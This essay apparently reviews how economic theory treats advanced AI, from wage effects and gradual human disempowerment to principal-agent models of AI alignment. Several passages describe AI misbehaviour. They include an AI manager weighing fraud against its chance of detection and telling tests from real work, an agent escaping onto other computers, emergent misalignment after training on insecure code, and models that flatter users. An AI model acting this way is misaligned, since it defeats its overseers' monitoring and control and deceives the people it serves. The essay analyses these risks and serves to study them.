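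Byrnes also disputes that a market will settle at some price. When a population grows, the newcomers find new things to do as well as competing for existing jobs, so wages need not fall. Factories usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. If both are true of AI workers, each increase in their number makes the next increase more attractive.

Suppose an AI worker costs £10,000 a year and earns its owner £12,000, and each doubling in the number of AI workers cuts the cost of each by 20%. If a doubling cuts earnings per worker by only 10%, the profit per worker rises from £2,000 to £2,800, and firms have more reason to expand. If a doubling cuts earnings per worker by 30%, the profit falls to £400 and becomes a loss at the next doubling, so the expansion stops. Whether the market settles therefore depends on whether earnings fall faster than costs.

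This is a fair criticism of the introductory supply and demand diagram, but not of economics as a whole. Arthur's model of lock-in has increasing returns, and growth theorists have equations in which output explodes. A market can also balance supply and demand every day while growing very fast. Shortages of chips or electricity might raise costs and slow this growth. Byrnes replies that human brains run on sugar and oxygen, so intelligence doesn't require rare materials, but we can infer little from this about how long it would take to build enough machines.

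His third complaint is that economists use GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, to judge how much AI is changing the world. Statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, so something that becomes nearly free counts for little, however much people use it. If housing and other goods stay expensive, GDP may grow slowly while daily life changes a great deal. The mistake is in how people use GDP, since economists know that it leaves out housework and free services like Wikipedia. AI that transformed most industries would probably raise GDP too, but people might notice other changes first.

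Byrnes considers his last complaint the most important. Students learn that two parties gain more by trading than by keeping apart, but if one party is much stronger, it may gain most by killing the other and taking what they own. This complaint does apply to the introductory theory of trade, which assumes that property is safe. *Post-AGI Economics* makes the same point, noting that many property rights are just database entries that depend on a state able and willing to enforce them. Economists such as Jack Hirshleifer have modeled groups that divide their efforts between producing goods and seizing them, so economics does have tools for this problem, but the usual analysis of automation doesn't include them.

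Even peaceful trade might not keep people in work. Economists often invoke comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at every task can still find work if the better workers are busy with something more valuable. If a robot can bake 1,000 loaves an hour and a person can bake ten, the person may still have a job while robots are scarce and needed elsewhere. But if anyone can run another robot for £1 an hour, ten loaves cost a penny to bake, so nobody will pay a baker more than a penny an hour. *Post-AGI Economics* stresses that the principle would still be true, but would no longer be much comfort to workers.

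### What economists say in reply

Some economists doubt that AI like this will arrive soon. Byrnes doesn't mind if they say so openly, but he objects when they base a forecast on that assumption without stating it. His example is a paper in which Daron Acemoglu assumes that no radically new AI techniques will appear within ten years.

*Post-AGI Economics* supports this objection with a calculation. If a forecast needs ten assumptions and each has a 60% chance of holding, all ten will hold only 0.6% of the time. The calculation treats the assumptions as independent, and a conclusion can still hold when one of them fails. One reader of the essay noted that predictions of explosive growth, or of a falling share of income for workers, don't obviously change if some of the consumers are AI systems. A critic therefore has to show which conclusion fails and why.

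Economists have been asking these questions for longer than Byrnes's essay might suggest. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, treated AI as a technology that replaces workers and identified inequality as one of its main challenges. *Post-AGI Economics* accepts that some economists are taking the problem seriously, and a commenter on it gives Anton Korinek as the main example. Autor (2026), in *LAIbor Economics*, a set of MIT lecture slides, contrasts the view that bottlenecks will limit AI's effects with the view that feedback loops will amplify them. He also asks how people will acquire judgment if AI does the routine work that beginners used to learn from.

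### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these institutions have needed people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Companies therefore have to make things that people want, and governments that need taxes and soldiers have to keep enough of their citizens healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than obvious ways to influence institutions, such as votes, strikes and boycotts, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

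AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people without any AI system trying to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, expect competition to make managers hand over more decisions to AI. As wages shrink, people account for less of the spending, and companies have less reason to please them. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers loses less revenue if it neglects its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their people more easily. Automated forces might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers may refuse.

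The argument about culture is similar. Until now, beliefs and customs could spread only through people, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep ideas circulating without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like an emotional and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about them, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, even models from other companies could imitate Sydney.

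A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, for example, they come to depend on it just as it stops depending on them. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the worst, AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

This is a version of the evolutionary account, in which competition has so far favoured institutions that look after people, at least up to a point. The historical evidence is mixed. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them terribly. Being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to cooperate, which usually requires rights or organisation. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have committed atrocities while depending on people, but think this dependence limited how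 long such institutions could last.

### Would owners and voters stay in charge?

One objection is that people will still own the companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may end, but says that a small fraction of people would still own capital and earn a large income from it. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies still largely work for their owners' benefit, even though a shareholder may have little idea what her companies are doing and many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. People might similarly own AI-run companies without understanding them.

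David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered in an interview with Robert Wiblin that England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. This comparison shows that owners can lose their position, though the aristocrats lost theirs to other people. The aristocrats also kept much of what they had, and many descendants of people who owned nothing became better off.

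*Dos Capital*, by the blogger thezvi, questions whether people would keep their capital if AI systems could own property too. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all capital, all capital earns 10% a year, and people spend half their returns while AI systems reinvest all of theirs. AI systems would then own half of all capital after about 99 years. At a 30% return, it would take about 37 years. A law against AI ownership could prevent this, as long as governments enforced it and owners didn't let AI systems make all the decisions about their property.

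Voters could also tax AI companies and share out the money. Pensioners show that people can have political influence without working, since democratic governments spend heavily on them. But most pensioners paid taxes for decades, and they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Norway shows that a country can earn vast sums from oil and remain a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes. These examples make it doubtful that disempowerment is inevitable, but neither involves a state that could manage without nearly all of its people.

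Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, and he thinks the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Local campaigns against data centres support his view that people won't stay passive.

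Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and propose taxes, limits on AI decisions and ways to measure human influence. They expect many of these measures to fail unless countries adopt them together, because a country that refuses to automate may fall behind. Jedlička is right that a steady decline isn't certain, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Conflict between countries could even push governments to automate faster.

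### What economists can already model

Economists have long studied cases in which private profit harms other people. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek (2019) explains that the theorem behind Adam Smith's "invisible hand" concerns the efficient use of existing resources and doesn't show that markets will choose the right inventions. He adds that competition can select for low standards, because when people disagree about whether a profitable product is ethical, the person with the fewest scruples is most likely to sell it.

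Governments can respond by limiting the harm, taxing it or selling permits for it. Suppose a company uses an AI system to manipulate people into buying things, earning £10 from each user and costing each user £15. A tax of £15 per user would make the practice unprofitable. But someone has to measure the loss to set the tax. If the AI system has also changed what users want, they may say they lost nothing, and an economist who measures harm by what people would pay to avoid it will find none.

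*Post-AGI Economics* compares people in this position with children, whose preferences their parents can easily change. Most economists take preferences as given, although a few, including Gary Becker, have studied how families shape them. Korinek doesn't expect economics to solve this problem alone, because a society must decide which values to protect before it can set the tax.

Once society has decided what it wants, economists can work with goals other than output. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) asks how to guide innovation for the benefit of workers, and finds that steering is more valuable when the social safety net is less efficient. Suppose an invention raises owners' incomes by £100 and lowers workers' wages by £60. If the government can transfer money without waste, the owners can compensate the workers and still gain £40. If half the money is lost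 in the transfer, full compensation costs £120, which is more than the owners gained, so it would be better to encourage a different invention.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that as technology reduces the value of labour, steering it becomes more useful at first. Past a certain point, steering becomes less useful and the best policy relies more on redistribution. The remaining steering should aim increasingly at human well-being instead of workers' productivity. This answers the charge that economists can only recommend more output. But it assumes a government that is willing and still able to help its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI might undermine that. Korinek wrote in 2019 that human decisions drive technological progress "at least for now".

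### Hiring someone whose aims differ from yours

Economists also study what happens when an employee knows more than her employer and wants something different. In a simple model, dishonesty doesn't pay if

p · L > g

where g is what the employee would gain, p is the chance that the employer finds out, and L is what she would then lose. If a bakery manager has a 10% chance of being caught and would lose a job worth £20,000 to her, a fraud has to bring in more than £2,000 to be worth the risk.

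The same model applies to an AI manager, but nobody knows what L should be. An AI system doesn't need a salary and can't go to prison. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, but that threat will affect its behaviour only if it has aims that retraining or shutdown would frustrate. On the other hand, the owner can record everything it does and test it with thousands of fake opportunities to steal, which would be impractical with a human manager. Such monitoring and testing raise p, provided the AI system can't tell the tests from real work.

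Another problem is that no contract covers everything that might happen. The economist Oliver Hart and his colleagues showed why it matters who has the right to decide in situations the contract doesn't cover. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the reward a developer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase without being told, because she knows roughly what her employer, her colleagues and a court would expect.

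Contract theory explains why better instructions alone won't be enough and why an owner should keep the right to overrule an AI system, but it can't guarantee that the system will comply. A court can enforce an owner's rights against an employee, but not against an AI agent that has escaped onto other computers.

### Where ideas and aims come from

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare today's large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. They think it is a mistake to regard the models as intelligent agents. A language model summarises an enormous amount of human writing, much as a price summarises the decisions of countless buyers and sellers. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's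 answers.

This approach draws attention to cultural changes that may not affect output or prices. Models are most accurate about what is common in their training data, so they may make people's writing and ideas more alike. They could also make them more varied, if developers build models that represent different perspectives and let those models debate. Farrell and colleagues also point to a conflict over money, because distributors of information want it cheaply and its producers want to be paid. Economists can analyse that conflict with their usual tools, but they have less to say about how a culture changes when millions of people consult the same few models.

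In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues claimed that large models aren't agents and compared them to library catalogues. That claim has become harder to maintain now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, which a catalogue couldn't do. But those agents were built on models trained on human writing, so a system can be both a cultural technology and an agent.

Engineers who study training can investigate where an agent's aims come from. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI system on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. An economist who knew only the reward would have wrongly predicted that the system would go to the coin.

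In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. This effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. What the model learned seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the intentions of whoever wrote the code.

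Such experiments can show what training did to a particular model, but not which models companies will sell or how many. A developer may know how to train a more honest model and still lose customers to a competitor whose model flatters them. Even after engineers explain why a flattering model exists, we need economics to explain why it spreads.

### Which questions suit economic theory?

Economic theory works best where people still own the assets, make the main choices and can enforce their agreements. Under those conditions, economists can estimate how much companies will pay for computing power, whether a tax will redirect research, and which workers gain when AI does only part of their job. The theory can still apply when AI does much of the work, as long as identifiable people gain or lose money from the result.

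Economists can help with questions they can't answer alone. For example, competition gives a bank a reason to let AI approve loans without human review. How far the bank goes will also depend on how reliable the AI is and who is liable for its mistakes, so economists need help from engineers and lawyers.

Economic theory can't reliably predict what goals an AI system will have after training, or whether a government that no longer needs workers will continue to respect their rights. It also can't determine what "better off" means once AI systems influence what people want. These are questions for engineers, political scientists and philosophers, though economists can work out the consequences of different answers.

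*Post-AGI Economics* suggests that economists who model the future state whether AI systems are agents, how the model treats their consumption, whether they own capital, and what form of government the model assumes. Someone forecasting chip sales for next year can reasonably assume that people will own the companies and that the law will stay much the same, but in a forecast of incomes in 2060, such assumptions could affect the result more than anything in the equations.
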